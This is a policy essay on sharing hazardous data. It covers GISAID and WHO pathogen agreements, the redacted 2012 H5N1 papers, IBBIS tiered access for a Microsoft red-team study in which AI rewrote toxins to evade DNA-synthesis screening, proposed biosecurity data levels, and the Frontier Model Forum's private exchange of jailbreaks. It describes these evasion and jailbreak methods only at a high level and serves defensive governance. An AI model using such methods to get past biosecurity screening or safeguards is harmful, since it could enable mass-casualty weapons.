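Scientists have begun to build alternatives to GISAID. *The 35th Annual Meeting of the Society of Virology (GfV) in Heidelberg* describes Pathoplexus, a database run by a scientific consortium that tries to combine openness with fair credit. It holds hundreds of thousands of viral sequences, compared with GISAID's 17.6 million for the coronavirus alone. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) argues that the WHO should run a database itself, with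 open but traceable access. It criticises GISAID as unaccountable, and the existing open databases as inadequate because they allow anonymous downloads and have almost no governance. A government that hosts a database could also cut its funding or block foreign users in a political dispute.

### The WHO's attempt to share the benefits

Indonesia's original demand for vaccines in return for viruses influenced a 2011 WHO framework for pandemic influenza and has since become part of treaty negotiations. On 20 May 2025, WHO member states adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement but postponed its hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS).

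Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, using a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO and databases it recognised. In return, they would get fair and rapid access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments under binding contracts between manufacturers and the WHO. GISAID asks users to acknowledge and try to work with the people who supplied a virus, whereas the annex would oblige companies to provide something of material value.

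Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models that negotiators discussed in July, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Both include the laboratory network, recognised databases and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may pass them on and when a company starts to owe anything. States also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements, with the WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer. By December 2025, more than 80 states had pressed for detailed contracts.

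In September, delegates discussed which pathogens the system should include and which databases it should recognise. They didn't reach consensus, but Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that they saw their positions converging. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

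Some critics think tying benefits to access is a mistake. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that it gives countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere. In 2016, for example, Brazilian law held up access to Zika samples and data, but the virus soon reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could easily obtain it. Love adds that restrictions hinder scientific collaboration and that it may be impractical to prove which company used which sequence.

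He would instead impose the obligations when a manufacturer asks a government to authorise or buy its product. This avoids restricting the data, and a company cannot sell a vaccine without going through that step. But the governments with the largest markets have the most leverage over manufacturers, and they are usually among the first to get vaccines already. A country in Indonesia's position would have to trust them to use that leverage on its behalf.

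## Dangerous biological findings: redaction in 2012 and tiered access since 2025

GISAID's rules cover credit for virus sequences and the WHO's planned annex covers who gets the resulting vaccines, but neither would do much to stop someone who wanted to use the data to make people ill. Knowledge that could help such a person is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread makes serious harm easier to cause.

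Information hazards are in some ways harder to guard against than privacy breaches. Participants in a genetic study can consent to certain uses of their records, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a new virus might infect. In the worst case, one misused finding about a virus could start a pandemic, harming far more people than a leak from dbGaP, which exposes the participants in a study.

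Withholding such findings can also lead to deaths, because the people who track outbreaks and develop vaccines often need the same information. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, has to weigh this risk against the risk of misuse. NSABB (2012) defines dual-use research as biological research that has a legitimate scientific purpose but that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security.

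### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1, the avian influenza virus that Indonesia had stopped sharing at the end of 2006, has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. Both laboratories had produced versions that could spread between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people do. The results could help health agencies recognise when a natural virus was becoming more dangerous, but they might also help someone make a dangerous virus.

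The NSABB reviewed both papers and concluded that they were dual-use research of concern. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the experimental data that would let others repeat the work or produce the same viruses. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented. The government agreed and passed it to the authors and journals as a nonbinding request. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported the request on 20 December.

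Redaction alone would have kept the details from influenza scientists as well as from criminals, so the government promised to set up a system for sharing them with people who had a legitimate need. The journals' cooperation depended on that promise. According to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*, Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal would probably comply if the government created such a system. The editor of *Nature* said researchers needed the full details for the sake of public health.

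### Why the access system never opened

The government had just over three months before the NSABB met to reconsider the papers, and export law was one obstacle to sharing the redacted details. American rules restrict the transfer of some technical information about dangerous pathogens to foreigners, but they exempt openly published research. Details cut from a paper would lose that exemption, and sharing them with a foreign scientist, even one working in an American laboratory, could then require a licence. Many of the people who most needed the details worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people. Under European export rules, the Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier obtain a licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

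Freedom-of-information law created a different problem, because it lets anyone request records held by a US federal agency and has no general exemption for unclassified research that might be dangerous. If the NIH had kept the full papers to give to approved scientists, it might have had to give them to anyone who asked. Classifying the papers would have prevented this, but most influenza scientists have no security clearance and could not have read them.

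There was also no agreed body to decide whether a laboratory in Jakarta or Beijing, for example, could be trusted with the H5N1 details. In a text quoted by the blog Emptywheel, *Science* supported the NSABB but said there was still no comprehensive international system for assessing such research and giving access to those who needed it. The NIH's data access committees dealt mainly with participants' consent, not the danger of misuse. An American agency would have been a poor choice so soon after Indonesia's quarrel with rich countries over its viruses.

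The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

The failure of the access system was only part of the reason the board changed its mind. According to NIH, the board also considered clearer explanations in the revised papers, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, advice from influenza experts and security information. It concluded that the findings were directly useful for influenza surveillance. But without an access system, the board could not withhold the details from the public without also withholding them from the people who watched for dangerous changes in the virus. Six of its 18 voting members still opposed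 publishing Fouchier's paper.

### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

A later dispute over dangerous findings began with a red-team exercise. Scientists making a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Most of these companies use software to check whether an order resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could rewrite a harmful protein so that it might still work but the software would no longer recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

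The researchers started with the toxin ricin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested the rewritten versions and found that their own screening missed them. The full study covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. heise online's *Study* reports that the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four screening systems. Results varied, and some systems flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

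The developers then repaired the software. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the repaired software caught 97 per cent of the rewritten proteins that computer predictions rated most likely to keep working. This is a large improvement, but companies still need to check who their customers are.

The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the harmful proteins, so it shows that the software failed to recognise the variants but not how many would have been toxic. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the repaired software.

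Horvitz and Wittmann treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw and kept it quiet until the people responsible could fix it. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought their first paper to their workshop in October 2023 and advised them not to distribute it. Wittmann recalls in a Microsoft podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then spent months testing fixes on other proteins. Around July 2024, it gave the details to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations that compete for orders but cooperate on screening.

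Deciding what to tell everyone else, and how, took much longer: between a year and a half and two years, according to Wittmann. The team posted a preliminary paper with many details missing in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version on 2 October 2025. Deciding what to disclose about an AI flaw may also take longer than the technical repair.

### How the IBBIS tiers work

Experts gave the team conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that others could check the results and build better defences, and some thought the details too dangerous to share at all. When the paper reached *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the information the team had withheld. In response, the team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, to hold the sensitive material and decide who could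 have it.

Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and one of the study's authors, explains in the podcast how they sorted the material. For each item they asked what a malicious person might do with it, and whether publishing it would make that easier than it already was, given that the AI design tools were public. Much of what they had cut from the preliminary paper passed this test, and they put it back in the published version. They divided the rest into three tiers:

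| Tier | Contents | Help it might give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The rewritten protein sequences | Some, by saving the work of generating them |
| Middle | The sequences, with a record of whether screening caught each one | More, by showing which ones the software missed |
| Highest | The code used in the study | Most, by providing a ready-made system |

The middle tier shows that two pieces of information can be more dangerous together than apart. An attacker who has only a list of rewritten proteins has many candidates and needs the test results to choose between them. Evaluators of AI models face a similar question when they decide whether to publish their test prompts with the models' responses.

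An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that is tailored to the material and includes a promise not to disclose it.

IBBIS based the process on the checks that DNA companies make on their customers, and intended it to favour access. Alexanian describes the approach as one "not of what gets you in but what gets you out". Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they lack one, which the NIH does not allow because it requires a university signing official. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can reply if they think IBBIS is wrong. This is better than the unexplained interruptions that GISAID's users complained about, but it is not an independent appeal.

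Horvitz's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay permanently for storage, distribution and the review of requests. It was modelled on the endowment of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which is meant to support the study for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS could no longer do the job, another trusted organisation would take over. These precautions are sensible because a repository that depends on short grants may close while its contents are still dangerous.

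IBBIS may declassify material once the risk subsides. For example, if companies stopped relying on the kind of software the study tested, a record of what that software missed would be of little use to an attacker. But Microsoft's account of the scheme mentions no date for reviewing what remains restricted, so the restrictions could linger, as the NIH's closure of summary statistics did.

Enforcement is probably the weakest part of the scheme. The NIH can suspend a scientist's access to a large collection of data that the scientist may need for years, and it funds many of the universities whose staff apply. IBBIS can refuse further requests and may be able to sue for breach of the agreement, but most applicants would lose much less from a dispute with IBBIS than from one with the NIH.

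### Why IBBIS succeeded where the government had failed

The H5N1 papers were already with the journals before anyone asked for redaction, and the dispute soon became public. Horvitz's team at Microsoft had far more time to negotiate with IBBIS and *Science* before releasing anything sensitive, because it chose when to reveal its results.

The sensitive information in Wittmann's study was also easier to restrict than that in the H5N1 papers. The most sensitive part of the H5N1 papers was a small amount of genetic detail that an approved reader could have remembered and passed on. That detail was also what surveillance laboratories most needed, so removing it would have taken away much of the papers' value. The main finding of Wittmann's study is that AI could disguise proteins from screening software and that a repair caught most of them, and readers can learn this without seeing any sequences.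 The people who need the restricted files are mainly those who build or test such software, so a small committee should be able to handle their requests.

By the time the paper appeared, companies also had access to a fix for the flaw. The withheld files could still help an attacker, but less than they would have two years earlier. Nobody could give people similar protection against H5N1 before *Science* and *Nature* published the papers on it.

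Giving the files to IBBIS, a private non-profit in Geneva that did not exist in 2012, avoided some of the legal trouble. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to records held only by IBBIS. Because the authors could choose the gatekeeper, no government had to accept another government's decisions about its scientists.

Export law remains a problem. An international funder of vaccine research told Carter and Butchello (2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*) that export controls might cover some of its databases and models and make them hard to share. IBBIS can presumably seek advice on a handful of difficult requests, but doing so for a repository with thousands of foreign users would be much more expensive.

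The endorsement of tiered access by *Science* also mattered, because scientists are more likely to accept restrictions on their data if they can still publish the paper. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that keeps its model of how epidemics spread closed for security reasons and has found few journals willing to publish results from a model that readers cannot examine. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

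Had IBBIS existed in 2012, it would therefore have solved only part of the H5N1 problem. It could have supplied a gatekeeper and kept the papers out of federal files, but laboratories in dozens of countries would still have needed the details, and any laboratory could have leaked them. A short jailbreak that still works on current models poses much the same problem. A large file of attacks that developers have already blocked is closer to what IBBIS holds.

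### What use of the tiers has shown so far

IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied for the data, how many it has refused or how long its decisions take. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is as generous as Alexanian intended, or whether scientists find the process worth the effort.

The scheme has been used at least once more, in July 2026, when Wittmann and colleagues published a follow-up in another journal and placed its supplementary data with IBBIS. They had cut the rewritten sequences into short fragments to test whether the repaired software still recognised them. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. They also warn that such software will stop working if AI learns to design harmful proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

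The follow-up shows that the arrangement can handle more than one paper. It is weak evidence about access for outsiders, because 12 of its 13 authors had also written the first study and already had the data. A better test would be whether a laboratory with no connection to the project could obtain the files and either reproduce the results or build a better screening tool. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other groups about similar arrangements for their data.

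### Five levels for pathogen data

The IBBIS tiers cover studies whose authors chose to restrict their own data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for a whole class of data, whoever produces it. The idea came out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. Two of the proposal's authors discuss this history on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026).

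The authors worry about AI models that learn from biological data and might then help someone design a more dangerous virus. The details are in a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
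|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, including whether they might cross between species | People with an accredited identity |
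| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use, in a secure system |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | People who pass advance screening, in a secure system with further checks |

For the top two levels, researchers would run their software where the data is held and take away only results that someone had checked. They also could not take out models trained on highly hazardous data, for much the same reason that the NIH restricts models trained on human genomes.

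### The case for restricting the data

Early experiments suggest that withholding data can limit what a model learns. Developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about them improved. This is reasonable evidence that the data matter, but it comes from a few models and doesn't establish that the five levels are in the right order.

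Restricting data is also practical because computing power and programming skill are widely available, whereas new laboratory results on dangerous pathogens take money and expertise to produce. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Restricting access to the finished model therefore achieves little if the data and code are public. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect some benefit for open science, since developers could release models more freely if the data needed to make them dangerous were hard to get.

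The companion paper proposes rules based on several lessons from the NIH. The rules should be clear enough that different reviewers treat the same data alike, and they should bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Decisions should come within a guaranteed time, whereas NIH committees can take months, and scientists should be able to appeal to a neutral body. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and help pay for secure systems that small laboratories could use. If Congress did not act quickly, the NIH could issue a first version for the scientists it funds.

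### Objections to the proposal

The levels are still too vague to meet the proposal's own standard. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people interpret that phrase differently. But their definitions of the four restricted levels use the same words. They acknowledge that the board would have to turn the categories into precise lists of viruses, types of data and quantities.

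It is also uncertain whether restricting the most revealing data would be enough. The proposal assumes that a model needs data from detailed experiments on how viruses behave to learn the most dangerous skills. It concedes that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models could generalise in this way. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it an open question whether controls could stop at data on human pathogens or would have to cover much more of biology. Broader controls would make it harder to argue that only a small part of science was affected.

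The access tiers may be broader than they first appear. BDL-1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect complex organisms, so a routine new influenza sequence would need managed access unless an exemption applied. GenBank would have to end anonymous downloads of new sequences like these, and tools that rely on open data, such as Nextstrain, might lose some of it.

The proposal deliberately exempts existing data. This avoids a futile attempt to recall files that people have already copied, but an attacker could still train a model on decades of published research. The controls would therefore take effect gradually, as new data became more important than old. They would also depend on other countries adopting similar rules, since a laboratory could otherwise publish the same results from abroad. Axios notes that the proposal came while the Trump administration was promoting rapid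 AI development and planning, under its Genesis Mission, to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

Secure systems would be expensive too, because training a large AI model inside one takes a lot of computing power. Some of the proposed protections are not ready. According to the companion paper, nobody has solved the problem of keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project, and it may be impossible.

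Outbreaks are the hardest case. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save many lives. Somebody would have to decide whether an outbreak was significant, and sharing often helps most in the first days, when the evidence is weakest. The board could restore the restrictions on new data after the outbreak, but data that laboratories had already posted would remain in circulation.

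## The Frontier Model Forum: a closed exchange between developers

The leading American AI developers exchange their sensitive records on much narrower terms than IBBIS, which will consider an application from anyone. Six companies supply the material, and only those six can receive it.

The Frontier Model Forum has six members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum does not lobby and answers to a board of its members' representatives. US tax law treats it as a business association, not a charity.

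### What the members agreed to share

The members spent about a year working out with their lawyers what they could safely exchange. Meanwhile they tried something simpler. When Anthropic published several ways to jailbreak models, and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. By 28 March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member had signed a voluntary agreement covering three categories:

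| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or tamper with it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting without human control |

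The agreement focuses on dangers to national security and public safety, so a chatbot's defamatory answer would not normally qualify. The Forum argues that this narrow scope lets each company send the people who build the relevant defences, without making them search through hundreds of minor reports.

None of the categories explicitly includes incidents or near misses. For example, the faulty test environments behind the Claude incidents would not fit easily, because the fault lay in the set-up, not the models, and nobody was attacking the models. A company could report what its models did as a capability of concern, but the more useful lesson would be about the set-up. The omission is odd because the Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels.

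### What the Forum has reported

In February 2026 the Forum gave its first account of what members had exchanged. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts about biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member companies.

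The jailbreak repositories are the most interesting item. Competitors have evidently given each other whole collections of attacks, which many people would have thought unlikely.

It is much harder to tell how useful this has been, because neither update says how many records were shared, how long recipients took to respond or how many flaws they fixed. "Concrete improvements" could mean that all six companies blocked hundreds of jailbreaks, or that each of them adjusted one filter. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, had already called the details of the agreement's use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists no progress report after the two from 2026. The Forum could publish totals without revealing the attacks, just as the NIH has for years published its numbers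 of requests, approvals and violations without exposing anyone's genome.

The members have also produced a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Officials had no such scale during the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The two companies involved, Amazon and Anthropic, endorsed the framework in statements that the Frontier Model Forum published. A common scale should make such disputes easier to settle, but the companies that wrote it also sell the products it rates, so an official deciding whether to restrict a model would probably want someone else to do the rating.

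### The exchange about distillation

The only specific exchange that journalists have described concerns distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models. It becomes "adversarial" when an outsider does it at scale in breach of the provider's terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) repeated its report the next day without independently confirming it.

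Safety is one reason to include distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House committee that a student model acquires its teacher's abilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the student's developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse it.

But the companies would want to stop distillation even if it were safe, because it helps rivals imitate their products. They also lose little by discussing it, since a company that reports an attempt to copy its model is reporting someone else's misconduct. The episode shows that competitors will cooperate against a common threat to their business, but it provides little evidence of how readily they admit their own mistakes.

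### Antitrust, confidentiality and cyber-threat law

Competitors who exchange information in private risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Few people would object if six companies told one another about a jailbreak, but they would if the companies also discussed prices, release dates or which customers to refuse. Capabilities of concern are the most awkward category to share, because warning rivals about what an unreleased model can do also reveals something about the company's next product.

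The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange within antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property. Its public descriptions explain this only through the narrow categories and a list of permitted uses. In June 2026 Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that their lawyers are still uneasy. He also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to federal agencies. Concerns about export controls and freedom of information had also obstructed the plan to share the H5N1 papers in 2012.

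Confidentiality terms can stop one member from passing another's records to outsiders, but only a statute could stop a court from ordering a member to produce those records in a lawsuit. A statute gives this protection to participants in NIH-funded studies.

The closest American statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability for sharing technical information about cyber threats in the way it prescribes. Companies can also share this information with competitors for defensive purposes without violating antitrust law, but the Act does not permit price-fixing or discussions of future competitive plans. Information that companies give the federal government under the Act is exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law.

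Congress wrote its definitions years before people began to jailbreak chatbots, and they fit AI safety records unevenly:

| Record | Does the 2015 Act seem to cover it? |
|---|---|
| The methods of hackers who tried to steal a model | Yes, this is ordinary cyber-threat information |
| Signs that someone is distilling a model through ordinary accounts | Unclear, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service |
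| A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen | Doubtful, because it defeats a safeguard without threatening a computer system or its data |
| A test result showing that a model could help design a weapon | Probably not, because nobody has attacked anything |

Even the clear cases are protected only temporarily, because the Act is due to expire again on 11 December 2026, when a stopgap measure runs out (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate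 stalemate*, 2026). A simple extension would leave the Act's definitions unchanged, so the Forum's members would still depend mainly on their own contract when they exchange jailbreaks and test results.

### When, to whom, for what uses, and who decides

Each member chooses when to share. The Forum has announced no deadline like the 24-hour limit in the Bermuda Principles, and its public descriptions include no requirement that recipients wait before using a record. It has also announced no date for releasing old records to non-members, even for jailbreaks that every member has blocked.

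Information shared through the Forum goes to the members' own technical teams. Someone who maintains the safeguards on Google's models can learn from a counterpart at Microsoft, but university researchers and government officials cannot take part in the exchange.

Recipients may use the information for nine safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. Members may also use a shared record of an attack to generate artificial training examples that teach a model to resist it. They can then put the improved model in a public product, which the NIH's rule for models trained on controlled genomes does not allow.

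It is harder to see how anyone could enforce the limits. An engineer who learns where a competitor's model is weak cannot forget it when the company plans its next product or sales campaign. The Forum's public descriptions mention no penalties, though a member that misused the information would presumably risk a lawsuit and lose the trust of the other five. The members' representatives oversee the Forum, so the companies that supply, use and benefit from the records also govern the exchange.

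### Companies and researchers outside the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a founding mandate that covers industry, civil society and government. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to" include them and exploring what it could share with governments. It also hopes to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It would then need a way to decide which outsiders could have them, much as IBBIS does for Microsoft's files.

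Small developers are unlikely to qualify as full members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A start-up that adapts another company's model for hospitals would not qualify, yet a jailbreak that works on the original model may well work on the adapted one. The start-up has to rely on its supplier to warn it about such jailbreaks.

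Open-weight developers pose a different problem because they cannot repair copies of their models that people have already downloaded. If a jailbreak works on an open model, an embargo until every affected copy is fixed would never end. Sharing the attack can still help the developer train its next model or warn the businesses that run the current one. Openness alone does not disqualify a company from the Forum, since Meta is a member and has released many open-weight models. But Chinese open-weight developers are unlikely to receive even this limited help from an exchange that members use to look for Chinese distillation.

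Academics often find jailbreaks and can report them to each company, but they cannot learn from the exchange whether a flaw is already known. The Forum does support outside research, and Meserole says it has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. Some of that research would presumably be more useful if the researchers could see which attacks the companies worry about most.

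### Proposals for a wider exchange

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the Forum already coordinates some leading companies, but they find gaps in who takes part, how deeply it deals with security and how well it supports day-to-day operations. They suggest an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Such centres collect reports from companies in one industry, analyse them, issue warnings and deal with the government on members' behalf.

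An AI centre could include major users of AI as well as its developers, and would handle incidents and near misses as well as vulnerabilities. Members might pay fees and have to contribute reports to receive them, which would discourage free-riding. Before passing on a report, the centre could remove names and proprietary details and sort the report's contents into access tiers. Gekker and colleagues also want research into a safe harbour for people who share information in good faith, because a larger membership would make companies more nervous about antitrust and liability.

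Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking deserves some caution because the sample was small and recruited largely through professional networks. Only five of the 30 people invited to the first interviews took part. Fourteen experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then rated the projects' importance at a workshop. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

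The scoring also gives enthusiasts so much weight that a few of them can decide the ranking. Participants rated each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. If all 14 participants rate a project 4, it scores 10. If two rate it 5 and the other twelve rate it 3, it scores about 15 and ranks higher. The researchers weighted the top rating so heavily because of how the scoring guide had described it.

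Three of the paper's authors are from Irregular, the testing firm, and another co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The paper declares these commercial interests. Irregular's staff helped to design the study, but the firm's declared interest is mainly in the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, so it gives no particular reason to distrust the result on information sharing. RAND, the research organisation that employed several of the other authors, also had independent reviewers check for bias.

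The ranking is evidence that this group wanted better sharing, but not that it wanted an AI-ISAC, because the participants scored the general priority before individual experts wrote the detailed proposals.

Meserole told Congress to do almost the opposite and strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. These channels include the Forum, ISACs in other industries, and voluntary arrangements between individual developers and the government. He has a point about speed, since the Forum needed about a year to agree terms among only six companies, but he also runs the Forum and so has an interest in seeing it strengthened.

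The US government has begun to organise exchanges of its own. In July, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that a new group would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The group could warn a water company or a hospital, which the Forum does not do. But in October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the government's latest AI security project did not appear to involve its own cybersecurity agency. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts would combine intelligence from several organisations.

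Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want a new standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would therefore affect what companies record and report, but would not replace an exchange of the attacks themselves.

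### Whether the exchange should stay closed

Six companies that know whom to contact can pass on a jailbreak the day they find it. A larger exchange has to check each applicant, and even the faster NIH committees took several days. Speed matters more for jailbreaks than for genomes because an attacker may already be using the jailbreak. Without published response times, outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's members share jailbreaks this quickly.

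A closed exchange also encourages candour. An engineer can admit that a safeguard failed without worrying that a journalist or regulator will find out. The Forum argues that sharing soon loses its value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. Companies have been slow to submit records to the AI Incident Database, which supports this view. A public database would almost certainly not have received the jailbreak repositories.

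Security is a less clear advantage. A closed exchange limits how many people could leak an attack, and these companies already hold dangerous material about their own models. But a thief who broke into a shared collection might obtain attacks on several leading models at once. Gekker and colleagues warn that any sharing system would be a valuable target.

Because the exchange is private, outsiders have to trust its members. All six might know about a serious flaw that would be expensive to fix, and the public would have no way of finding out. GISAID's secretive leadership lost the trust of scientists who depended on its data, even though those scientists could see the sequences. Governments may learn some of the same facts through separate agreements or mandatory reports, but they cannot check those reports against the exchange.

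Exclusion harms competitors as well as users. If members make safer products because they know about attacks that other developers don't, membership in the Forum becomes a commercial advantage. Members would then have an incentive to keep rivals out or to delay the expansion they have promised.

In September 2026 the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He was complaining about who writes the rules for AI, not about the exchange of jailbreaks, and his company competes with those he accused. No public evidence shows that the Forum's members have used the exchange to collude. But people might suspect it because, in the cooperation on distillation, three competitors are acting together against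 other competitors for partly commercial reasons.

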